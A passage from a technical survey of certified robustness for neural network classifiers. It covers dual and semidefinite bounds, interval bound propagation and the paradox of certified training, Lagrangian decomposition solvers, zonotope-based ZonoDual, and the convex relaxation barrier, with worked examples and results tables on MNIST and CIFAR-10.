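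One such choice can be checked by hand. For any k > 0, the product t·g is at most (k·t² + g²/k)/2, because the difference is a square. Using this for both products with k = 2.25 bounds the drop by

1.125·(t₁² + t₂²) + (2s₁² + 8s₂²)/4.5 ≤ 2.25 + 2.22 = 4.47.

The margin is therefore at least 0.03, so the network is robust. No choice of multipliers for the triangle relaxation can prove this. But neither bound is always tighter, because the semidefinite bound allows every neuron to switch freely, even one that stays on over the whole ball, while the triangle relaxation treats such a neuron exactly.

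During training, gradient descent updates the multipliers together with the weights. The main computation is finding the top eigenvector of one matrix for each pair of classes. Ten classes give 45 pairs, and each training step uses nine of them. The bound on the drop depends only on the weights, so the same bound holds for every image in the dataset. Solving the SDPs from scratch for a network trained in another way took about eight hours.

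The resulting MNIST network had 500 hidden neurons, an ordinary error of 4.2% and a guaranteed error of at most 35% at radius 0.1. Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same architecture trained against their own bound, which allowed a direct comparison:

| Bound used in training | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound | Triangle dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
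| Triangle dual | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained against the other, although attacks succeed on only a minority of images in both cases. A certified figure therefore depends on both how robust the network is and how well it suits the bound. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later extended semidefinite bounds to deeper networks and obtained useful guarantees on networks trained for other bounds.

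### Random projections, residual networks and cascades

The computation needed for Wong and Kolter's dual bound grew with the square of the number of hidden neurons. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduced this to linear growth by estimating the terms of J that took the most computation.

One of these terms is ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁, and computing it exactly takes one vector per input coordinate. It can instead be estimated using random vectors with entries from the standard Cauchy distribution. The product of ν̂₁ with such a vector has the same distribution as ‖ν̂₁‖₁ times a single standard Cauchy number, whose absolute value has median 1. The median absolute product over many random vectors therefore estimates the norm. Fifty random vectors can replace the 784 needed for a digit image. The relaxation term l·max(ν, 0) can be estimated the same way, since max(ν,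 0) is half the sum of |ν| and ν.

An estimate may be too high or too low, so it cannot certify robustness. Wong and colleagues therefore use it only for training, then compute the bound exactly on the test images. On the small MNIST network, training with 50 projections gave a guaranteed error of 4.99%, compared with 4.48% for training with the exact bound. With ten projections, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took less than a minute.

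They also extended the dual to residual networks, in which skip connections carry a layer's output past the next few layers. Each operation has its own dual operation, and the dual of a skip connection is a skip connection in the opposite direction. Software can therefore assemble the dual network one operation at a time, much as it assembles a gradient computation.

These changes made it possible to train on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. At radius 2/255, a residual network with 107,496 hidden neurons had a guaranteed error of 46.11%, compared with the previous best of 80%, and an ordinary error of 31.72%. At radius 8/255, the guaranteed error was 78.22% and the ordinary error was 71.33%. An epoch took 28 minutes.

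Wong and colleagues found that the robust loss often drove many of a network's weights to exactly zero, leaving much of its capacity unused. They therefore used a cascade, a sequence of networks in which each trains only on the images that earlier ones could not certify. An image passes along the sequence until a network certifies its label. The cascade lowered the guaranteed error to 36.41% at 2/255 and 70.95% at 8/255, but it raised ordinary error at 2/255 to 35.93%.

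The cascade figures call for more caution than those for single networks, because a certificate from one network does not guarantee that the same network will answer at nearby inputs. Suppose the first network mislabels x but cannot certify that label, and the second network certifies the correct label. At a nearby input x′, the first network may be able to certify its wrong label. The cascade then returns that label for x′, even though x was counted as robust.

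### Multipliers from a second network

Any multipliers give a valid bound, so a program can also guess them. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) trains a second network to do this. The second network takes the classifier's activations on an image and the image's label, and outputs multipliers. Both networks train together. The classifier learns to fit the data and to have a good bound, while the second network learns to tighten that bound.

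The method uses a second network to predict the multipliers in a Lagrangian dual. These multipliers can take any real values, so a poor prediction loosens the bound but cannot invalidate it. Similar images tend to need similar multipliers, so the second network can learn a general rule instead of solving a new problem for each image.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, Dvijotham and colleagues' method gave a guaranteed error of 4.44%, compared with Wong and Kolter's 5.82%. On SVHN at radius 0.01, the guaranteed error was 37.56%. The method also gave the first nontrivial guarantee on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03 (roughly 8/255), with a guaranteed error of 73.33% and an ordinary error of 51.36%. It matched Wong and Kolter's MNIST result in six minutes instead of five hours. Dvijotham and colleagues estimated the speedup at about 25 times after allowing for their faster graphics card.

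They also tested the simplest predictor, which always outputs zero. Zero multipliers remove every link between the layers from the Lagrangian and leave only the bounds on each layer's values, so the result is the interval bound. Training with zeros gave a guaranteed error of 5.00% on MNIST, against 4.44% for the best learned multipliers in the same comparison. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 72.21% and 70.79%. The learned multipliers helped much less than the looseness of interval bounds on ordinary networks would suggest.

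### Why intervals work in training

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) then showed that intervals alone could beat the dual defence in most settings. The loss combines ordinary cross-entropy with the cross-entropy of the worst scores the intervals allow. Training begins with a radius of zero and no weight on the interval term, and gradually increases both. The method works poorly without the gradual increase in radius.

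Interval training cut the best guaranteed error for a single network from 3.67% to 2.23% on MNIST at 0.1 and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The dual defence stayed ahead only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with an error of 46.11% against 49.98% for interval training. For a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals and two minutes with the dual bound and 50 random projections.

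Interval bounds are very loose on most networks, but training changes the network to suit them. Gowal and colleagues compared the error that intervals alone could guarantee with the figure from a MILP solver, which fell back on a linear program when it ran out of time:

| Dataset and radius | Interval bound on error | Solver's bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
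| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

At the larger radii, the crude bound is almost as good as the solver's, possibly because of how the networks were trained. In the small network, for example, the interval bound is 2p below the true worst case, so training can close the gap by pushing p toward zero.

This adaptation explains how loose bounds can work, but not why they work better than tight ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network at radius 0.3 with five different bounds. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network by plotting certified images against radius and taking the area under the curve.

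| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox: intervals at unstable neurons only | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval inner bounds | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's fixed slope | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

Intervals also gave the best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 29.0% against 24.3% for the next best bound. Every bound was used to train the same architecture, so the advantage can't have come from intervals being fast enough to train a larger network.

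### Continuity, sensitivity and over-regularization

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to optimization. If one bound is always tighter than another, the best weights for the looser bound certify at least as many images under the tighter one. A perfect optimizer would therefore never do worse with the tighter bound. Gradient descent does do worse with some tighter bounds, such as hBox, which is provably tighter than interval bounds.

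They point to two properties of the loss. The first is continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the weights should not make the bound jump. Take a neuron with pre-activation x + w, where x ranges over [−1, 1], and let the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and the lower bounds are

- intervals: 1
- CROWN: 1 if w ≤ 0, and w if w > 0
- fixed slope: (1 + w²)/2

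CROWN's bound falls from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, because the rule for choosing the lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1. Just to the left of zero the gradient is zero, so it gives gradient descent no information about the drop.

The second property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The fixed slope avoids the jump, but its bound already contains w² after one neuron. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first-layer weights by a distance δ and write the output bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. The degree stays at 1 for intervals at any network depth, but for CROWN and the fixed slope it can reach 6M² in a network with two hidden layers of width M, or 60,000 when M is 100. These degrees are upper limits, and the actual bounds may be simpler, but high-degree functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

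A controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues supports the role of continuity. They widened the intervals before every ReLU. With a constant widening of 2, the trained network reached a certified accuracy of 73.4%. They then varied the widening between 0 and 2, which made the bound tighter but discontinuous. With a few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%, but with a thousand times as many it fell to 11.3%, about the level of guessing. A large number of discontinuities can therefore ruin training even when the bound is tighter. The existing bounds were hard to repair because changes that improved one property often damaged another, and none of the modified bounds beat intervals.

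Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the explanation by smoothing the loss instead of changing the bound. They replace the loss with its average over small random changes to the weights, which is continuous and has shallower local optima. One of their methods estimates the gradient of this average from loss values alone, by comparing the losses for pairs of opposite random changes.

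On a very small MNIST network at radius 0.1, ordinary gradient descent reached 68.47% certified accuracy with CROWN's bound and 82.46% with intervals. Adding smoothing and starting from an adversarially trained network raised the CROWN result to 85.00%. On a somewhat larger network, the same two changes raised CROWN from 90.04% to 91.53% but lowered interval training from 91.23% to 87.02%. The adversarially trained start alone therefore doesn't explain why the ranking changed.

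Smoothing did not help enough at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with smoothing reached 22.19%, below the 25.72% of ordinary interval training. Crude gradient estimates and short training runs may explain part of the shortfall. Balauca and colleagues say it is unknown whether continuity, smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

A rival explanation is over-regularization, the conjecture that tight bounds constrain the weights so strongly that the network can no longer fit the data. Jovanović and colleagues attribute it to the work that introduced CROWN-IBP, and the unused weights found by Wong and colleagues show that training against a dual bound can have this effect. But looser bounds should constrain a network more, as the interval bound does with its double penalty on p. Over-regularization can explain why certified networks lose ordinary accuracy, but by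 itself it predicts that interval bounds should perform worst. Interval bounds still performed better when Jovanović and colleagues varied the regularization and other training settings.

Regularization may instead help intervals at large radii, where Balauca and colleagues suggest that the network needs the stronger constraint intervals supply. Their results at small radii fit this view. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, CROWN's bound with ordinary gradient descent reached 53.16% certified accuracy, against 45.36% for intervals, and smoothing added less than two points. Gowal and colleagues also found the dual defence ahead in this setting. The paradox is therefore strongest at large radii. The optimization explanation has better experimental support than over-regularization but does not cover every result.

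### Dual bounds in current training

Later methods keep the well-behaved interval loss and reduce its excessive constraint on the network. MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), minimizes

(1 − w)·(loss on an adversarial example) + w·(loss from interval bounds),

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. The first term underestimates the worst-case loss and the second overestimates it. Their mixture guarantees neither, so a low training loss no longer proves anything. The proof comes afterwards from a separate verifier, which can use much tighter bounds than training did.

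The mixture improves both ordinary and certified accuracy. Balauca and colleagues list a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255 that has 78.82% ordinary and 63.24% certified accuracy. Plain interval training of the same architecture gave 67.49% and 55.99%. The VNN-COMP 2026 report gives certified accuracies of up to 66.04% at 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255 for the 2026 MTL-IBP networks, although verifiers still run out of time on some images.

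| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual bound, one residual network (2018) | 53.89% | 21.78% |
| Dual bound, cascade (2018) | 63.59% | 29.05% |
| Intervals (2018) | 50.02% | 32.04% |
| MTL-IBP, best networks (2026) | 66.04% | 35.49% |

The architectures and verifiers differ between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. At 2/255 the 2018 cascade comes within three points of the 2026 figure, but its ordinary accuracy is only 64.07%, and its certificates have the gap described above.

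The leading training methods largely no longer use the backward pass that computes J. Their interval term still follows the original idea of minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and it is the dual bound with all multipliers set to zero. Tighter dual bounds are now used mostly after training, in the verifiers that certify the finished network.

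## Lagrangian relaxation and decomposition

A verifier that runs after training can take seconds or minutes on each image, which leaves time to search for good multipliers. The backward pass makes this search unnecessarily hard because it computes each layer's multipliers from those of the next layer. The slopes α of successive layers therefore multiply one another, and the bound is not a concave function of them, so gradient ascent may stop at a poor local maximum.

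Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* by using a dual whose multipliers can each take any real value independently. With the pre-activation bounds fixed, the dual bound is jointly concave in the multipliers, so every local maximum is global. The learned multipliers in the previous section belong to a dual of this kind.

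### A price on each equation

The method keeps the true activation functions and relaxes the equations that link the layers. In the small network, it lets a and b take any values between −2 and 2, whatever the input is. The equations a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ may then fail, so the method adds each violation to the margin, multiplied by a price:

L = 4.5 − ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(b) + s·(a − x₁ − x₂) + t·(b − x₁ + x₂).

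This function is the Lagrangian, and s and t are its multipliers. When a and b are the values the network computes, both brackets are zero and L equals the margin for any s and t. The minimum of L over all combinations of values, including those the network cannot produce, therefore cannot exceed the true worst-case margin.

Without the equations, no term of L contains more than one of a, b, x₁ and x₂, so the minimization splits into small independent problems:

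- Neuron a: minimize s·a − ReLU(a). This function bends only at 0, so its minimum is at −2, 0 or 2, and equals the smallest of −2s, 0 and 2s − 2.
- Neuron b: minimize t·b − 2 ReLU(b). The minimum is the smallest of −2t, 0 and 2t − 4.
- Input: minimize −(s + t)·x₁ − (s − t)·x₂ over the square. The minimum is −|s + t| − |s − t|.

Adding the three minima to 4.5 gives the dual function, which is a valid lower bound for every s and t:

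| Multipliers (s, t) | Neuron a | Neuron b | Input | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | −4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| (0.25, 0.5) | −1.5 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 1) | −1 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |

Setting both multipliers to zero gives the interval bound again. The backward pass produced the pair (0.5, 1), which gives the optimum of the triangle relaxation.

### The dual function of a deep network

For a deeper network, Dvijotham and colleagues also put multipliers on the equations y = ReLU(h). In the notation of the backward pass, let νᵢ₊₁ hold the multipliers for hᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢyᵢ + dᵢ, with νₖ = −c, and let ωᵢ hold those for yᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ). As before, ν̂ᵢ stands for Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁. With the signs arranged for a lower bound on the margin, the dual function is

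D(ν, ω) = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀdᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ min [ν·h − ω·ReLU(h)] + Σ min [(ω − ν̂)·y].

The last two sums run over the hidden neurons. Each h ranges over [l, u], and each y ranges over the outputs possible for that range. For an unstable neuron, the first minimum is the smallest of ν·l, 0 and (ν − ω)·u, and the second is the smaller of 0 and (ω − ν̂)·u. For a stable neuron, comparing the two ends of its range is enough. The table for the small network used ω = (1, 2), which equals ν̂, so the last sum is zero.

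Evaluating D takes one multiplication by each transposed weight matrix and a few comparisons per neuron, which is about as much computation as a gradient pass.

### Climbing towards the best multipliers

To improve the multipliers, the program measures how much the solutions of the small problems violate the equations. At (0.25, 0.5), the minimizers are a = 2, b = 2 and the input (1, −1). For that input, the equations give a = 0 and b = 2, so the violations are 2 and 0. These are also the derivatives of the bound with respect to s and t, so the program should raise s and leave t unchanged.

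A step of size 0.125 leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the bound is −0.5, the best possible. A step of twice that size leads to (0.75, 0.5), where the bound is −1.5. The dual function is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, so a long step can cross a kink and descend on the other side. At a kink, the method may follow any of several slopes, called supergradients, or subgradients when the problem is written as a minimization, as in Dvijotham and colleagues' work. Programs usually shrink the steps over time and can keep the best bound found so far.

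Every value the search produces, including the −1.5 after the long step, is a valid lower bound. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore call the method "anytime", and in their image experiments they stopped the search after 300 seconds for each pair of image and rival class. They also suggest using the same search to tighten interval bounds on the pre-activations.

### Why the true ReLU gains nothing here

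Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the best value of D equals the optimum of the triangle-relaxed linear program, even though the Lagrangian contains the ReLU itself.

Each neuron's small problem is linear in the pair (h, y). A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, because a point between two others can't have a lower value than both. For a ReLU that hull is the triangle, so replacing the ReLU's graph with the triangle inside a small problem doesn't change the minimum.

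The small network shows how the extra accuracy is lost. At s = 0.5, the problem for neuron a has two solutions, a = −2 and a = 2, both with value −1. Their average is a = 0 with an output of 1, the false point that the triangle relaxation allowed. Neither solution agrees with the input (1, −1), which gives a = 0, but their average does. No value of s removes this disagreement, since raising s makes −2 the solution and lowering it makes 2 the solution. The gap to the true worst case therefore remains.

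### Other activations and other inputs

Keeping the true activation does help with generality, because the method needs only the minimum of a one-dimensional function. For the sigmoid σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), the function ν·h − ω·σ(h) has its minimum either at an end of the range or where its derivative is zero. The derivative vanishes where

σ(h) = (1 ± √(1 − 4ν/ω))/2,

which has solutions only if ν/ω lies between 0 and 1/4. The program evaluates the function at both ends and at any solutions inside the range, then takes the smallest value. It must check every candidate, because missing the true minimum would make the bound too high and the proof invalid. Tanh works the same way.

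A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, so Dvijotham and colleagues handle those inputs together. They assume in turn that each input is the largest and run a one-dimensional search for each case. For an activation with no convenient formula, they divide the range into short pieces and bound ν·h and ω times the activation separately on each piece, with shorter pieces giving a tighter result.

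The allowed inputs can also form any bounded set over which a linear function is easy to minimize. Suppose an attacker may change only one coordinate of the small network's input. Then a and b range over [−1, 1], and the input's contribution becomes −max(|s + t|, |s − t|). At (s, t) = (0.5, 1), the bound is 4.5 − 0.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is the exact worst case, reached at the input (1, 0). The same rule can limit the number of altered pixels in an image. The program then sorts the pixels by how much each can lower the bound and adds up the largest reductions.

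For ReLU networks the method reduces to a known linear program, so Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with sigmoid and tanh activations. Its guaranteed error rates nearly matched the error rates found by an attack for radii up to 2/255. The earlier semidefinite bound gave a useful guarantee only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. These radii are modest compared with 0.1, or about 26/255, where networks trained against a dual bound had usable guarantees on MNIST. But the test shows that the method can certify networks trained without regard to the verifier.

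They also applied it to a classifier that predicts, day by day, whether a software repository will pass 40 commits within 250 days. The dual bounds determined which predictions an attacker could cause each day by changing the features by up to 3%. A second program then combined the days to bound how often the prediction could switch.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that verification is easy when the network has a single hidden layer and a smooth activation, and the perturbations fill a small enough Euclidean ball. An iterative method then converges to the exact worst case. Each step computes the gradient at the latest point and moves from the center of the ball to its surface in that direction. They say these assumptions don't hold in most practical situations.

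### Cutting the network in fewer places

The dual function D splits the network at two places per neuron, before and after the activation. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) splits it at only one. The method starts from the triangle relaxation and makes two copies of every hidden pre-activation. Copy A comes from the earlier layer's outputs, and copy B enters the ReLU. The method relaxes only the constraint that the two copies are equal, so it needs one multiplier per neuron instead of two.

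Each block now contains a ReLU layer and the linear layer that follows it, with the connection between them intact. The small problem for an unstable neuron is to minimize ν·h − ν̂·y over its triangle. A linear function over a triangle has its minimum at a corner, and the corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The dual function is therefore

q(ν) = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀdᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ min(ν·l, 0, (ν − ν̂)·u),

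with the last sum over the unstable neurons, plus the minimum of a linear function for each stable one. For the small network, this is the same function of s and t as before.

Wong and Kolter's bound J is the value of q at one particular point. When ν̂ is positive, their rule ν = ν̂·u/(u − l) makes the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) tie for the lowest value, l·ν. When ν̂ is negative, the corner (0, 0) is the lowest and contributes nothing, and stable neurons also contribute nothing. The remaining terms give the formula for J, so a solver can start from the result of a backward pass and improve it.

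### The dominance theorem

Bunel and colleagues prove that q(ν) ≥ D(ν, ω) for every ν and every ω. The proof compares the two functions neuron by neuron. In q, a neuron contributes the minimum of ν·h − ν̂·ReLU(h). Adding and subtracting ω·ReLU(h) turns this expression into

[ν·h − ω·ReLU(h)] + [(ω − ν̂)·ReLU(h)].

The bound q minimizes the sum of the two brackets over a single h, while D minimizes the first over h and the second over a separate variable y. Minimizing the two terms separately cannot give a higher total, so D is never tighter than q.

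The difference can be large when ω is badly chosen. In the small network, ν = (0.5, 1) gives q = −0.5. If ν stays the same and ω is (0.5, 1), half its ideal value, D is −3.5. The minimizers in D then include a pre-activation of −2 and an output of 2 for neuron a, a point far outside the triangle.

When ω equals ν̂, the second bracket vanishes and the two bounds are equal. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes q as D restricted to these choices, a smaller space that always contains the optimum. Both duals therefore have the same best value, the optimum of the triangle-relaxed linear program. The theorem matters because solvers rarely reach that optimum in the time available.

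### Two solvers

The first solver follows the supergradient, as Dvijotham and colleagues did. It updates each multiplier in proportion to copy B minus copy A and uses the Adam optimizer to adjust the step sizes.

The second is a proximal method, which adds a penalty of (copy B − copy A)²/(2η) for every neuron. In the small network, the supergradient solver encounters a jump from 2 to −2 as s passes 0.5, which makes the multipliers oscillate. The penalty removes the jump. At s = 0.5, every point on the top edge of the triangle has the same value, and the penalty selects a = 0, which matches the input (1, −1).

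The penalty multiplies variables from neighboring blocks, so the problem no longer splits into independent parts. Bunel and colleagues handle this with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the penalized objective with a linear approximation, finds the best corner of the feasible set for it, and moves part of the way there. A formula gives the best length for each move. The method makes only two passes over the network, block by block, before changing each multiplier by (copy B − copy A)/η. Two passes don't fully solve the penalized problem, so its value isn't a reliable bound. Evaluating q at the final multipliers gives a valid one.

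Both solvers use the same operations as ordinary forward and backward passes, so a GPU can bound many neurons at once, and several hundred linear programs fit on one GPU.

### Comparison with Gurobi and the earlier dual

Bunel and colleagues compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs. They trained it on adversarial examples at radius 8/255 and computed bounds at 12/255. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the exact optimum of the linear program on four processor cores, and the dual methods ran on one graphics processor. They plotted the gaps to Gurobi's optimum but did not report average figures. In equal time, the supergradient solver gave consistently tighter bounds than Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average.

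Two further tests help explain the ranking. Inserting the multipliers found with the earlier dual into q improved most of the bounds, consistent with the theorem, but optimizing q from the start worked better. Stopping Gurobi after about as long as 400 proximal steps take made its bounds much worse and saved comparatively little time, because each Gurobi step takes so long. On a normally trained network at 5/255, the advantage over the earlier dual was larger, and on some images that dual was still loose after 1,040 steps.

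De Palma and colleagues found that the dual solvers took about a thousand times as long as a single CROWN pass to compute these tighter bounds, although a few steps already removed the loosest of CROWN's bounds. The extra time can be worthwhile inside an exact search. On another network with 6,244 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues' search took 2,912 seconds per property on average with Gurobi, 1,049 with the earlier dual and 891 with the proximal solver. Gurobi used a single processor core, so part of the gain over Gurobi comes from hardware.

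Later verifiers have mostly returned to searching over slopes. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes state-of-the-art verifiers as using linear relaxations with optimizable slopes. With fixed inner bounds, the search over slopes has the same optimum as q, and it can also tighten the inner bounds. Lagrangian derivations are still useful for adding new constraints. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses one to add inequalities to bound propagation, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) does the same for constraints that involve several neurons at once.

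### Zonotopes keep neurons together

All the bounds so far confine a layer's pre-activations to a box. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase et al., 2022) replaces the box with a zonotope, which is defined by a center and a list of vectors called generators. The zonotope contains every point reached by starting at the center and adding each generator multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the small network, the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce exactly the diamond of possible pairs described earlier, |a| + |b| ≤ 2.

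The problem for neurons a and b is now a joint one: minimize s·a + t·b − ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(b) over the diamond. At (0.5, 1), this function is −1 at the corners (2, 0) and (−2, 0), −2 at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and 0 at the origin. Its minimum is −2, while the box gave −3. The bound becomes

4.5 − 2 − 2 = 0.5,

which is the exact worst case and certifies the network. Even the multipliers (0, 0) give 0.5.

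The true ReLU now makes a difference because the neurons constrain each other over the diamond. Over a box, each neuron varies independently, so the convex hull of the joint graph is just the triangles taken together. The false output of 1 for neuron a came from averaging a = −2 and a = 2 while b stayed at 2. But (0, 2) is a corner of the diamond, so it isn't an average of other points in the diamond, and neuron a can only have its true output there, 0.

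### Making the joint problem affordable

The small network's joint problem is the whole verification problem, but it is easy to solve because it has only two neurons. Jordan and colleagues prove that, in general, minimizing a sum of linear and ReLU terms over a zonotope is equivalent to verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard. Their method, ZonoDual, therefore relaxes the joint problem again by dividing each layer's neurons into small groups.

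With one neuron per group, the zonotope is a box and the bound is the same as the older one. ZonoDual starts with groups of two neurons, which give two-dimensional zonotopes. A two-dimensional zonotope with g generators has 2g corners, and the minimum must lie at a corner, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. A program can list these candidates in time proportional to g·log g and reuse the list at every step of the search. Jordan and colleagues pair neurons to make the zonotopes as unlike rectangles as possible.

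After the search, the program merges some pairs into larger groups and evaluates the dual function once more, using a MILP solver for each group. This is usually needed only in the later layers. The solver can stop early because its lower bound on the group's minimum is enough for a valid result. ZonoDual is thus a hybrid method that combines exact reasoning within groups of about 20 neurons with multipliers between the layers.

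Deeper layers need a zonotope that encloses the outputs of the ReLUs before them. DeepZ builds one by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adding a generator for the distance between them. In the small network, this replaces ReLU(a) with a/2 + 0.5 ± 0.5 and ReLU(b) with the same expression in b, so the margin's range is −0.5 to 6.5. Wong and Kolter's fixed slope gave the same range, and Jordan and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general. They also shrink the zonotope with limits from other methods, such as the interval limit of 4.5.

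### What the zonotopes add in practice

Jordan and colleagues measured running times on an MNIST network with 5,196 ReLUs at radius 0.1. One setting bounds only the output, and the other first tightens the bounds of every neuron:

| Method | Output only | Every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Bunel and colleagues' decomposition | 2.5 s | 15.4 s |
| Triangle linear program | 4.8 s | 2,132 s |
| ZonoDual, pairs only | 10.9 s | not tested |
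| ZonoDual with MILP groups | 23.1 s | 51.7 s |

In the last row, the decomposition supplies the bounds for every neuron and ZonoDual then improves them. The linear program is faster than ZonoDual when only the output needs a bound, so the abstract's claim that ZonoDual beats it in both tightness and running time holds for running time only in the second setting. In the second setting, the plain decomposition came close to the linear program's bound in less than a hundredth of the time.

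A test on a smaller MNIST network, with 960 ReLUs, separates the stages of the method. Jordan and colleagues report these bounds, where higher is tighter:

| Stage | Bound | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps with pairs | −16.52 | 6.0 s |
| One evaluation with medium groups | −11.73 | 7.4 s |
| 50 further steps with a MILP solver | −10.95 | 161 s |
| One evaluation with larger groups | −5.63 | 169 s |

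The 50 steps with a MILP solver took over two and a half minutes and raised the bound by less than one. The two single evaluations took under ten seconds together and raised it by about ten. Exact reasoning was therefore most useful at the end, after fast steps had found good multipliers.

The share of MNIST images proved robust shows how much this matters for certification. The figures for CROWN, PRIMA (which relaxes small groups of neurons jointly) and β-CROWN come from the β-CROWN paper, so the times are only roughly comparable:

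| Network and radius | CROWN | Decomposition | ZonoDual | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100, 0.026 | 16.0% (1 s) | 19.8% (7 s) | 28.5% (24 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
| 8 layers of 100, 0.026 | 18.2% (1 s) | 19.1% (15 s) | 21.8% (19 s) | 42.8% (301 s) | 62.0% (103 s) |
| 5 layers of 200, 0.015 | 29.2% (2 s) | 33.2% (8 s) | 41.8% (28 s) | 69.0% (224 s) | 77.4% (86 s) |
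| 8 layers of 200, 0.015 | 25.9% (6 s) | 27.4% (17 s) | 29.7% (26 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |
| Small convolutional, 0.12 | 15.8% (3 s) | 16.6% (6 s) | 52.6% (38 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

Zonotopes tripled the share that the decomposition could prove on the convolutional network but added less than three percentage points on the eight-layer networks, possibly because the enclosing zonotope grows looser with every layer. β-CROWN, which splits neurons into cases, proved more on all five networks and was faster on the convolutional one. Jordan and colleagues note that ZonoDual could supply bounds for such a search, but they doubt it would overtake β-CROWN, whose bounds take much less computation and so let it solve millions of subproblems.

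Chiu and colleagues later bounded a similar joint problem for Euclidean balls, minimizing a weighted sum of ReLUs over the image of a ball under a linear map. Their semidefinite dual requires a dense matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which takes too much computation to enforce directly. They instead require each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any matrix that meets this stricter condition also meets the original one, so the bound remains valid, though it may be looser.

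## How tight a dual bound can be

ZonoDual certified the small network by bounding neurons a and b together. The triangle relaxation cannot certify this network with any choice of multipliers, and a large family of other verifiers has the same limit. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

### The barrier

The family contains every method that bounds each activation function separately, using a convex lower curve and a concave upper curve that are valid between the neuron's pre-activation bounds. It includes interval bounds, CROWN, DeepPoly, Wong and Kolter's dual, and the Lagrangian of Dvijotham and colleagues. The activation can be a ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or max-pooling over non-overlapping windows.

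The region between two such curves is convex and contains the activation's graph, so it also contains the graph's convex hull. For a ReLU, that hull is the triangle. Every other method in the family therefore allows all the points that the triangle relaxation allows, and possibly more, so its minimum can't be higher. The same argument applies to the pre-activation bounds, which are minima and maxima over earlier layers. LP-ALL, which solves the linear program exactly for every neuron in turn, therefore gives the tightest possible bounds in this family.

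Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the minimum of the relaxed problem, so moving to the dual cannot give a tighter bound. Using a Lagrangian that contains the true ReLU does not tighten the bound either, and they extend this result to other activations.

To measure how much this matters in practice, they ran LP-ALL on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows error rates under attack for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack and the MILP solver give lower bounds on the error, and the other figures are guaranteed upper bounds.

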